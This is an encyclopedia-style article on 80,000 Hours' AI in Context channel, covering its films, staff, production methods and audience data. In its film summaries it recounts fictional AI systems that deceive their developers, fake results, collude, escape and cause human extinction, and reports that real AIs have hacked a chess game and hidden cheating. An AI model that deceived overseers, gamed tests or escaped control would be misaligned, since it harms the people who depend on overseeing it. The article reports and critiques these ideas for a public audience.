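# AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours YouTube channel on AI risk

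## What the channel is, who makes it and why it was started

AI in Context is a YouTube channel about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, launched it on 9 July 2025 with Aric Floyd, a former actor, as host. The channel mainly makes long documentary-style films and had released three by the spring of 2026. The team also posts short videos on Instagram and TikTok. The first film dramatised AI 2027, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that describes a rapid path to AI far beyond human ability. The film had passed ten million views by March 2026. Most figures on the channel's audience and costs come from the team itself.

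### 80,000 Hours and its turn to AI

The organisation is named after the approximate number of hours in a career. It argues that people who want to do good should think hard about how they spend those hours, because some jobs do vastly more good than others. Its research and advice are free. For more than a decade it published its research mostly as text and audio, through a career guide, long articles, a newsletter and a podcast of long interviews. It also runs a job board and has a team of advisers who hold about 1,400 one-to-one calls a year. In its review of the period up to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that in 2024 people spent 157,000 hours on its website and about 375,000 hours on its podcast.

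80,000 Hours developed within the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It used to work on many causes, including global health, animal welfare and pandemics. In early 2025 it announced that it would focus its active effort on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

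80,000 Hours made the change because it thinks AI able to do most economically valuable thinking will probably exist by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. (It chose a cautious date so that its strategy page would stay current.) It argues that such systems could help a small group seize power or design terrible weapons, or could pursue goals of their own and push humans aside. It also thinks one more capable person may make a big difference, because only a few thousand people work on these problems and governments have not yet settled the laws and norms. 80,000 Hours (2026) still calls itself "cause-neutral" and says it would change course if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

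The channel's work refers throughout to superintelligence and loss of control. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Loss of control is when humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. It could happen without superintelligence, but the channel's films mostly treat the two together.

Some supporters regretted the narrowing. In forum comments, Messinger (2026), who runs the video team, granted that the switch was a loss for the kind of effective altruism that stays neutral between causes, but held that it was right for the world. She thought the real disagreement was about how near and how severe the danger is. Writing in a personal capacity on 27 October, she said that she might die because "we don't have control of AI", and that it could happen very soon. People who share that estimate will see little reason for an advice organisation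 to keep a balanced portfolio, while others will see a general-purpose institution lost to a single cause.

### Why it went into video

Before starting the channel, 80,000 Hours made two explainer videos of about ten minutes each, one on AI and one on catastrophic pandemics. They condensed the organisation's "problem profiles", long articles that each make the case for working on a particular global problem. Phoebe Brooks, a writer and director, devised the videos and wrote the scripts, then revised them with help from staff and outside experts. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the organisation's podcast, narrated the videos. For the one on AI, Brooks's crew built a tiny city out of circuit boards and filmed it with macro lenses.

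80,000 Hours thought that many people who would value its research found long articles hard to read. It also estimated that, for each extra hour of attention from new people, promoting a video cost about a hundredth as much as promoting an article, or a tenth as much once production costs were included. Paid advertising took the AI explainer past a million views. It had only about 500 likes at that point, and one forum reader said the ratio looked suspicious.

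80,000 Hours decided in mid-2024 to set up a video programme, encouraged by these experiments and by a general shift in audiences from text to video. It had also spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorships of other people's YouTube videos, but an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not bringing in its most promising users cheaply enough. It therefore cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and shifted effort towards content that people would find without paid promotion, starting with video.

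The new programme was meant to be "personality-driven", unlike the explainers, which had an unseen narrator. According to 80,000 Hours, it aimed to cause career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk, and motivate people to act. The longer-term ambition was to have several channels with different hosts, or to make films for streaming services.

In the filmed podcast, a host questions an expert at length, largely for listeners who already care about the subject. *AI in Context* instead looks for a story and explains the technical points through it. The podcast moved to video in late 2024, and by June 2025 YouTube accounted for 64% of the time people spent with it.

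That division of labour has since become less clear. The podcast team now calls itself the studio team and has four hosts, according to an August hiring post (De Santis, 2026). Two of them, Rodriguez and Rob Wiblin, present their own explainers and monologues on subjects such as Chinese access to American chips or what the new Congress could do about AI. The organisation's recent releases include these as well as 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a talk by the researcher Paul Christiano. At its launch, AI in Context had left room for news, skits and short explanations. Much of the topical work seems to have gone to the studio team, and under the current strategy the video programme has the narrower job of making long, story-led films about AI risk that look expensive.

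### The launch post and its four points

Floyd and Chana Messinger, the head of video, introduced the channel in a forum post that they signed as Chana and Aric. They wanted the first film to leave viewers with four ideas:

- superintelligence is plausible;
- it might come soon;
- it might determine much of how the coming years and decades go;
- it is not on track to go well.

The team chose a scenario over a straight argument because nobody yet knew the channel. They thought a video titled something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" would depend more on viewers already trusting them, whereas a good story would give strangers a reason to watch. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust in the presenter than an abstract model whose assumptions are stated. Both could be right, since a story probably needs less trust to hold someone's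 attention for half an hour but more trust to be believed.

Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced the channel's third film in *New Video*. They said that they had been "circling around the central message" in the first two, and that this time they wanted to go through at least one whole argument for fearing human extinction through loss of control over AI.

Another complaint under the launch post was about where the channel sends people. One commenter followed the links from the film to the job board and found that three of the top five listings were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies racing to build the technology that the film warns about. He thought safety work inside such firms had often helped them ship products, and that inexperienced applicants deserved a clearer warning. A member of the job board's staff replied that it does not list roles at these companies that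 advance AI capabilities, and that it posts only jobs it expects to do good. The objection is stronger for a mass-audience film than it was for the articles, because viewers who click through from YouTube may not have seen the caveats about working at AI companies that a longtime reader of the organisation's website has had many chances to read.

### Whom it addresses

80,000 Hours as a whole aims at English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, whom it describes as unusually able and open to thinking impartially about how much good different actions do. The website leans towards the younger end of that range, while the video team tries to cover all of it. Younger people switch careers more readily, but older people can often contribute sooner, so the broader audience fits an organisation that expects change to come quickly.

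The launch post described the intended viewers more loosely, as thoughtful people who had followed AI lightly, perhaps since ChatGPT came out, and had not made up their minds. Chana and Aric hoped to offer them a better framework than the ones in circulation, such as the view that AI is all hype or that we should build it as fast as possible. Floyd's greeting on 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* page has the same tone: "AI is now everyone's problem. Let me catch you up."

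In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Messinger (2025) judged that the channel's viewers are much less likely than 80,000 Hours' usual readers to belong to the target audience, and are probably less engaged than someone reading an article. But far more of them would never have come across 80,000 Hours otherwise. She also said that the team lacks good data on who is watching, so these comparisons are informed guesses about YouTube audiences.

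For the first months the team did not worry much about whom to target. Shortly before the second film came out, Messinger wrote that they were still finding out whether they could make good videos, and that targeting could wait. This makes some sense, because an extra viewer from outside the target group costs almost nothing. But 80,000 Hours also believes that a small number of people account for most of the impact in the fields it cares about. If so, a film with millions of viewers would be worthwhile if it reached a few of those people or changed what the wider public takes seriously. The programme's stated aims include both and do not rank them.

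### The people

Messinger started as head of video in February 2025. She previously taught high school mathematics and then worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, according to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*. She leads the programme and helps with producing and writing.

Floyd, whom she brought in, is the face of the channel and one of its main scriptwriters. Messinger attributes the first film's success partly to his charm on camera and partly to his knowing the subject well enough to have his own opinions. He is also a bottleneck, and in May 2026 the organisation advertised for an "operational partner" to work alongside him in Berkeley, at $125,000 to $145,000 a year. 80,000 Hours' *Open Position on the Video Team* (2026) describes someone who would redraft sections of script when he is stuck, watch his email, and ask him whether he is avoiding any part of the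 writing. Koehler (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*, also listed two part-time contracts to support him.

Brooks, who made the earlier explainers, comes from film and lives in London. She produced and edited the channel's first film, and produced, directed and edited its second. She did much to shape the channel's look, which was partly accidental. The team had expected to make explainers like those of the news site Vox, and Messinger recalled that they "weren't exactly aiming for 'cinematic'".

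In March 2026 the team announced that Brooks now worked for it full time and that it had hired Sage Bergerson to handle operations. It had also contracted another editor and animator, and it planned to have Brooks, Floyd and an outside writer each work on a different script at the same time. The two staff hires doubled the video team to four, out of 50 people in the whole organisation, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. The same four were on the team in May, while the organisation as a whole took on about 20 new staff in the first half of 2026.

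80,000 Hours employs the team and runs the channel as one of its programmes. A registered charity, the 80,000 Hours Foundation, handles donations and owns the intellectual property, while a sister company houses the staff and programmes. The organisation cost about $10.4 million to run in 2024, the year before the channel started, and said in September 2025 that it was not fundraising. Its review from that month does not give a separate budget for video or identify a donor who funds it.

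### The films so far

- 9 July 2025: *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a 34-minute dramatisation of the AI 2027 scenario.
- 2 October 2025: *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, on the day in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting Nazi content and calling itself "MechaHitler".
- March 2026: a film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone.

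The channel also carries a short trailer, which Messinger does not count as a video. The second film won a People's Voice award for documentary storytelling in 2026. The Webby Awards' *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* (2026) lists the award and credits Brooks, Messinger, Floyd and the editor Daniel Recinto. By May 2026 another film was in production, with Brooks as its creative lead.

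## What the three long videos say, and how critics judge them

The channel's first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The forecast describes month by month how AI might get from the unreliable assistants of 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He had published an earlier forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT, that could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. The other authors are Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean.

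They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They wanted the scenario to be accurate and did not mean it as a recommendation.

### The scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional composite of the leading AI companies. In 2025 it sells agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. It builds the next model, Agent-1, mainly to speed up its own research, and keeps the full version to itself. By 2026 Agent-1 speeds that research up by 50%. Each model helps build its successor, so progress keeps accelerating. China nationalises its AI research and, in February 2027, steals Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes software better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Its successor, Agent-4, does a year's worth of research every week.

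These systems also become misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Agent-2 mostly tries to do what people ask, though it flatters them. Agent-3 has learned to fake good results, and because it no longer reasons in English, the safety team cannot tell whether it is becoming more honest or just better at lying. Agent-4 knows it has different goals from humans and works against them. The safety team finds evidence of this, but no proof, while Agent-4 plans to make the next model serve Agent-4's goals.

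A committee of ten executives and officials must now decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with China two months behind. In one ending, it votes six to four to keep using it. The next model wins the government's trust, colludes with its Chinese counterpart and arranges a peace treaty that puts a single AI in charge of everything. Humanity dies out because it is in the AI's way. In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build safer systems whose reasoning they can read. Poverty disappears, but the ten committee members hold most of the power in the world.

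### How the film stages it

Floyd opens with the authors' claim that superhuman AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution, then gives reasons to trust them. He lists what Kokotajlo correctly predicted in 2021, including the rise of chatbots and American controls on chip exports, and plays a clip of a politician who has read the scenario. He also reveals the ending early, saying that the authors predict human extinction "unless we make different choices".

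He explains the technical points with props and comparisons. Blocks stand for the computing power that went into GPT-3 and GPT-4, and when the story reaches a model with a hundred times as much, he admits he doesn't have enough blocks. He uses the spread of Covid in March 2020 to show how accelerating growth surprises people. He compares Agent-2 to Leslie Knope, the earnest official in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*, and Agent-3 to a company that breaks the law because its owners told it only to maximise profit. He also pauses the story to say that real AI systems have already hacked a computer to win at chess, and have learned to hide their cheating when caught.

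80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* explains that clips from an interview with Kokotajlo run through the film. When the committee votes, Floyd asks viewers to pause and decide what they would do. One of the scenario's authors then says that the race ending came first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, and that the slowdown ending shows humanity "muddling through and getting lucky".

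After the endings, Floyd says that events are very unlikely to follow the plot exactly, and includes objections from several experts. One calls the happy ending a fantasy because researchers in it make AI safe so easily. Another thinks the public would never accept either branch. A third has been hearing for 12 or 15 years that AGI is close, and expects it to take at least another decade. Others think the last stages would go more slowly, and one guesses 2031. Floyd then says that "none of these experts are questioning whether we're headed for a wild future." 80,000 Hours later played the video's full soundtrack on its podcast.

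He ends with three lessons: AGI could arrive soon, we should not expect to be ready for it, and it will affect jobs, power and geopolitics.

### What the film leaves out

The film does include critics' objections, but they start 26 and a half minutes in, according to the chapter list in Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. The average viewer watches 29% of the film, or about ten minutes, so many people must have seen the frightening build-up and none of the objections.

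A forum commenter argued that the film also lacks the most important caveats. The commenter wrote that the scenario's conclusions depend on its authors' intuitions, and that critics of their forecasting model had found that its headline results came largely from its design, regardless of the input data.

In an interview on the organisation's podcast, Kokotajlo explained how the authors arrived at one of their numbers. Luisa Rodriguez asked him how AI systems could transform the physical economy in about a year. According to 80,000 Hours, he began with the speed at which American car factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War. He reasoned that Elon Musk seemed perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. So the authors guessed that the transformation would be about five times faster than the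 wartime one. This is a reasonable way to approach a question without data, but someone with different hunches would get a different answer, and people who only watch the film will not learn how much of the timetable depends on guesses like this.

Floyd's narration also omits that 2027 was only the authors' most likely year for AGI. Their median dates, by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, but one appears in the story in March 2027. The authors added a note about this to the scenario's website in November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings". The film's description does link to a post in which Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028.

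The same commenter objected to the scenario's use of a graph by METR, which tests AI systems. The graph tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it "misguided" to predict future abilities from this graph, and the research writer Nathan Witkin thought METR's method had too many errors to support any meaningful conclusion.

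The forecasters have since conceded part of the point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the approach had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows how long a task an AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers. They now rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds programmers up, and also look at AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to each, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

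The commenter's last complaint, probably the fairest, was that the film overstates agreement among experts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In his first lesson, Floyd says nearly the opposite, that no "grand discovery" seems to stand in the way. In another survey, from late 2023, AI researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's. Floyd's remark about a wild future may well be true of the experts he shows, but a viewer could easily take it to describe the whole field. Both surveys are now old, so they are better evidence of what the film left out in July 2025 than of what researchers think today.

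*Superintelligence?*, a student's critique on a University of Texas website, calls the film "wildly speculative". It predicts that AI progress will suddenly plateau because extra data and computing power will bring only marginal gains, but this has not happened so far.

### How the forecast stands in late 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, have been checking it against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. By August, they and Halstead put it at 70–90%. They thought the scenario had been right about the automation of coding in early 2026 and about the gap of a few months between American and Chinese models. But China had not, as far as they could tell, merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American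 companies had weaker security than the scenario assumed. The biggest numerical miss was public opinion, since the survey they had chosen showed no rise in how much people cared about AI.

Their dates for future milestones first moved later, then earlier again. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028.

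A bigger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

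The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, this acceleration has come five months earlier than in the scenario.

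That "if" matters because, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its study. As recently as August, the speed-up from AI was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. The new forecast therefore relies heavily on one study of one company. It still makes the first half of the film look much less far-fetched than it did to many viewers in 2025, but it has little bearing on whether an AI would secretly turn against its makers, or on either ending.

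In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which tries to answer the question the film leaves with its viewers. It sets out a way to delay superintelligence, and the group calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of".

### A story without an argument

The team wanted to start with a story because they thought strangers would need less trust to follow one. A commenter had replied that specific predictions require more trust. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Matt Reardon mainly objected that the film does not make an argument.

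He is mostly right. Floyd explains how an AI could come to deceive its makers, but gives little reason to think it probably would. To support this part of the plot, Floyd offers an analogy with training an animal, another with a job applicant who hides that he only wants the money, and a couple of real cases of cheating. Otherwise, he relies on the forecasters' record and on the experts who take them seriously. That may make viewers curious, but it gives them little to say to a friend who thinks the whole story is nonsense.

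The story had an emotional effect on some viewers that the text lacked. One reader of Chana and Floyd's launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, already knew the scenario but "didn't get as emotional" reading it as when watching the film. Another forum user showed the film to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. Someone who had been avoiding AI 2027 to protect their mental health found that Floyd's manner helped them through it. Another viewer was left with dread and felt that nothing could be done.

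On YouTube, too, people complained of fear-mongering. Others found the film too speculative, thought it overstated what language models can do, or disliked the way it sets the United States against China. Floyd does say in the film that the race is not about any one country being evil. Whether the film is alarmist is harder to settle, because that depends mostly on whether the danger is real. 80,000 Hours lists the complaint about speculation in its retrospective but does not answer it.

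### The MechaHitler film

The second film covers a real incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok, which could post directly on the social network X, went from fairly neutral commentary to Nazi content and sexual harassment. 80,000 Hours traces this to an accidental system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before it talks to anyone) that was "surprisingly similar to the intended one".

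Floyd then discusses how xAI works, its attitude to safety, and how Elon Musk went from urging caution about AI to a more mixed position. He also uses the incident to introduce jailbreaking (getting an AI to ignore its safeguards), competition between companies, the concentration of power, and loss of control. The team left out parts of the story to make room for these topics.

The incident actually happened, and Reardon thought the second film did better than the first. But the incident is a modest example of loss of control, since xAI could still rewrite Grok's instructions. It does show that a leading AI company failed to foresee how a small change in those instructions would affect a product already in public use. Anyone who finds that worrying in a chatbot has some reason to worry about more capable systems, but the film's viewers still need an argument that such systems could cause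 extinction.

Viewers argued more about Musk. Some thought the film was too hard on him and called it political or "woke". Others thought it was too soft, and one wondered whether the team had been generous "for legal reasons". Some also refused to believe that Grok had turned out this way by accident. 80,000 Hours was somewhat reassured that the two camps were balanced and that few people seemed angry. This response suggests the film did not come across as a partisan attack, but it does not show whether Floyd was right to give xAI the benefit of the doubt.

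### Sable and the case for extinction

The third film, *The AI book that's freaking out national security advisors*, makes the argument that the first one lacked, which it takes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms, a colleague of theirs, explained the core of the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks that if people build something vastly smarter than themselves and its goals conflict with theirs, its actions will probably wipe them out. Harms thinks such a conflict is the default, because training does not reliably produce the goals the trainers wanted. Similarly, evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans invented birth control.

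The film presents this argument through another story. The middle part of the book is about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic, which escapes and eventually causes a pandemic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight changes the team made in its retelling. Some just shorten the plot, since the film had only 40 minutes for both the story and the argument. In the book, for example, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attracting attention.

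Other changes make Sable more like today's AI. The book's Sable is a single mind with a lasting memory, running on 200,000 chips, and it thinks in strings of numbers that humans cannot read. The film's Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in tokens, the fragments of words that current language models use. It also retrains itself directly, whereas the book's version slips thoughts into its answers so that Galvanic's own training will reinforce them. AI in Context says it does not consider the book unrealistic, but wanted to show that a dangerous situation may not require a major technical breakthrough.

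These changes bear on a dispute about the book. One reviewer objected that its plot depends on Sable gaining both the ability and the desire to escape overnight, which makes everything its developers learned from earlier models useless. Other readers deny that the story needs such a sudden leap. Removing the new technology made the team's Sable less exotic, but it also changed the book's explanation of why safeguards that had worked on earlier models fail on this one. The team defends the idea of a sudden jump on the film's landing page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, by citing the large gains OpenAI's o1 model made on a reasoning test.

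Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours to understand his whole outlook. He also spoke to people with very different views of the book, including Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Floyd does not agree with everything in the book, but he writes in 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* that he found it compelling and was more worried after reading it than before. He closes the film with Soares's analogy about a plane, which he "can't get out of [his] head". He also leaves viewers some hope, noting that people have so far managed to live with nuclear weapons on high alert.

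The team was more open about dissent this time. The description under the first film links to its authors' revisions but to none of their critics. The third film's landing page lists six critiques of the book or its authors, two of which dispute the comparison with evolution.

Another is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who complain that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. They single out the Sable story, which takes up one of the book's three parts. Their criticism resembles the complaint that the channel's first film was a story without an argument, but it seems too harsh to say that the book has much the same fault, because its reasoning has steps that a viewer can examine and reject, and the first film has few. The film based on the book still relies partly on the story to make its case, and the story doesn't always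 succeed. One viewer, commenting on the announcement by 80,000 Hours, could not tell how releasing a virus helped Sable to stop its competitors, or why it did what it did in the run-up to extinction. Another liked the film but suspected that it was too technical for a general audience.

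## How a video is made and how it finds its viewers

The team made its first film in about nine weeks and its second in about eleven. Messinger describes a thirteen-week production calendar, which is longer because it starts with a week or two of rest after the previous launch. The team then spends one or two weeks choosing a topic, about four writing, a few days filming and roughly a month editing, though these stages overlap.

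### Choosing a story and writing it

The team keeps a running document with dozens of possible topics, along with papers and odd facts they would like to talk about. Before choosing a topic, they ask people they know for more ideas. For each of the best candidates, they then draft a possible title, an opening hook, the main plot points, and arguments for and against making the video.

The team spent almost no time finding a story for the first film, because the forecasters had already written one. The second film was partly a test of whether the team could work without a ready-made story. They chose the Grok incident because many people had heard of it, it was by turns grim and funny, and it offered enough material for a long film. They had also guessed from the first film that viewers wanted an absorbing story, high production values and a length of about 35 to 40 minutes, so they kept to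 all three.

Writing limits how many films the channel can release. Messinger said in a forum comment that a script takes so long because the team has to find the right structure, decide what viewers should take away and create an emotional arc. For the same reason, she doubts that shorter films would save much work. She wrote that editing time grows with length, but that the story determines how long a film needs to be, and that a five-minute video probably wouldn't do well on YouTube anyway.

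Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on the drafts. The team was still changing the first two scripts at the last minute, which caused stress and extra filming.

The problem remained in May 2026, when 80,000 Hours advertised for a writer to sit with Floyd for three or four hours a day during the three to four weeks of intensive scriptwriting each quarter. The advertisement, *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team*, compares this to pair programming, where two programmers work on the same code together. The writer would keep asking what a viewer will be thinking at each point in the story. As an example of useful criticism, the advertisement gives the comment that a section is boring because it explains a mechanism before the audience has a reason to care.

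### Filming and editing

The team rents a studio for two or three days, usually through the booking site Peerspace, and hires a director of photography, a gaffer (who runs the lighting), a sound operator and assistants. According to Messinger, the cinematic look comes from the lighting, the sets and professional cinema cameras. For the second film, the team rented a large industrial studio in the San Francisco Bay Area and got props from Amazon and a prop house. Messinger later thought some of them were unnecessary.

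The team records the interviews separately, often by video call. During editing, they sometimes notice that a technical point is unclear or that the ending is weak. Floyd then records a voiceover, or the team films again, which can mean renting a second studio.

The first two films each took about four and a half weeks from the end of the shoot to release. One round of feedback can produce more than 200 comments, from small notes like "this cut feels fast" to questions about whether to reshoot a whole section. The team keeps several versions in progress at once, so colleagues can comment on one while the graphics artists work on another and outside reviewers watch a third.

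Technical advisers have to approve each film before release. Steven Adler and Alex Lawsen did this for the third. The team also writes a newsletter and social media posts, builds a landing page and cuts short versions for other platforms. It now aims to release films midweek, ideally on a Wednesday, to leave a few working days for adjusting the title and thumbnail. The first film came out on a Wednesday and the second on a Thursday.

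### Why the third film took longer

More than five months passed between the second film and the third. Messinger and Floyd said they had decided not to publish in the last quarter of 2025 because of the holidays, and had then attempted something fairly ambitious. The team also tried a much longer writing period. The extra time makes sense for a film that had to fit in a complete argument as well as a story, but it is hard to reconcile with the team's sense of urgency. In January 2026 Messinger wrote that anything slower than an average of three months per film seemed bad to her, given the weight she puts on advanced AI arriving soon. She was not sure whether they should publish as often as once a week.

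The first three films came out about four months apart on average. Having three people work on different scripts at once, as planned, could shorten the gaps, although one of the three is Brooks, who also leads editing and production.

### Thumbnails and titles

A thumbnail is the small picture that represents a video in YouTube's listings, and the team keeps changing it after release. Messinger considers this work "crucial" to the first film's success. She explains in *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* (2026) that each film gets dozens of thumbnails, most of them made after it comes out.

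The team launches with a few favourite thumbnails and compares them using YouTube's testing tool, which shows up to three versions to different viewers at the same time. Someone checks the results almost continuously for the first few days. If one thumbnail does well, the designers make more like it, and if none does, they try something quite different. They also change the title, but usually not at the same time as the thumbnail, so they can tell which change made the difference. Sometimes, when views are low, they stop testing and leave the best version up while YouTube looks for an audience.

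YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that the testing tool picks the version that produces the most watch time. The tool does not use click-through rate, the share of people shown a thumbnail who click on it, because a thumbnail can attract people who then find they have opened the wrong video.

YouTube expects a test to take anywhere from a few days to two weeks, but the team usually reads the results after about six hours. Messinger found that the numbers often change a good deal between the third and sixth hours, then tend to settle. Six hours can be enough because a test depends on having enough viewers, and a video that is spreading quickly can attract as many in an afternoon as a small channel does in weeks.

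YouTube notes that people who already know a channel are more likely to be among the first to see a new video, so the thumbnail that is winning a test after six hours may be the best one for existing fans but not for strangers. The team also drops a thumbnail that is clearly failing without waiting for statistical significance. Anyone who keeps checking a test and stops it when the gap looks large will sometimes mistake chance for a real difference. Stopping early is probably worth that risk in the first days after release, when a bad thumbnail could lose the video many views, but it makes general lessons about thumbnails less reliable.

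The team has learned that large text works in thumbnails, graphs do surprisingly well, and Floyd's face helps in some cases. Including an enthusiastic viewer's comment has had mixed results. The team also found that dramatic phrases such as "dark reign" don't necessarily make better titles.

Messinger believes the team made at least two of its three winning thumbnails after release. The team makes most of its thumbnails after release, so roughly this result would be likely even if the later ones were no better on average. It still fits her view that nobody can reliably pick the winner beforehand. The team once tested thumbnails in paid advertisements before a launch, but the results did not match those on YouTube very well.

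### The audience so far

The team expected its first film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it had 178,000 by the third day. When the film had passed three million views, the channel had more than 100,000 subscribers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Expression of interest*, a notice for contractors. The film had about six million views when the second one came out in early October.

Messinger published fuller results for both films in December 2025. Watch hours are the total time viewers spent watching, and average view duration is the share of a film the average viewer watches.

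| As of December 2025 | First film (AI 2027) | Second film (MechaHitler) |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| Average view duration | 29% | 35% |

She thought views of both had "very much tailed off" by then, but the first film gained more than a million further views by 10 March, or about 14,000 a day. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a notice published that spring, gives more than three million views for the second film and more than one million for each of the three. It gives no separate figure for the third, which suggests that the third was still the least watched about two months after its release.

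About 97% of those who rated the first film on YouTube liked it. The channel gained one subscriber for every 45 views of that film and one for every 54 views of the second.

The average view durations look low as percentages of video length. Messinger included benchmarks from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which put a solid figure for long videos at 40–50%, though she thought this seemed much too high. A forum commenter pointed out that minutes are a fairer measure, because fewer people will sit through a long video. The average viewer watched about ten minutes of the first film, compared with two to three and a half minutes of 80,000 Hours' two earlier explainers, which had similar percentages (23% and 35%) but were much shorter.

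The second film's figures are inconsistent. The same commenter calculated that if the average viewer watched 35% of it, they watched for about 13 and a half minutes. But 419,000 hours divided among 2.7 million views comes to just over nine minutes each, about the same as for the first film. One of the numbers may be from a different date. With these figures, it is uncertain whether viewers watched the second film for longer on average.

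### Why the first film spread further

Messinger attributes the first film's success to many things, including its story, strong opening and emotional ending. She also thinks it stood out because it looked much more expensive than most YouTube videos. Viewers often praised the lighting, and some guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he looked too perfect. She thinks the channel's publishing frequency and subscriber count probably matter less.

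She is unsure why the second film did less well, but guesses that a second film from a new channel is less of a novelty, and that the story "trails off" in its second half, without the emotional climax of the first. People also shared it less in group chats and on social media. Visitors from outside YouTube made up 4% of the first film's traffic and 1.1% of the second's.

The gap is partly because the first film had been out for three months longer. About twelve weeks after release, the first film had roughly six million views and the second had 2.7 million. The first therefore had a little over twice as many views at the same age, compared with more than three times as many in the December totals.

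Sharing directly explains very little of the remaining gap. It brought in about 356,000 of the first film's 8.9 million views (4%) and about 30,000 of the other's 2.7 million (1.1%). Without those views, the first film would still have been about six million ahead in December. Early shares could have mattered more if they prompted YouTube to recommend the film widely, but the traffic percentages cannot show whether they did.

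Novelty probably doesn't explain the difference either, because on most days after the second film came out, more people watched the first, which was by then three months old. The difference seems to come from the films themselves, or from YouTube continuing to recommend videos that have already done well.

The subject probably helped a great deal. A BBC World Service video about AI 2027 was unusually successful for the broadcaster, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as her average. These videos are the closest thing to a comparison, because they covered the same scenario in different styles. They suggest that a plainer film from AI in Context might also have done well, though perhaps without reaching ten million views.

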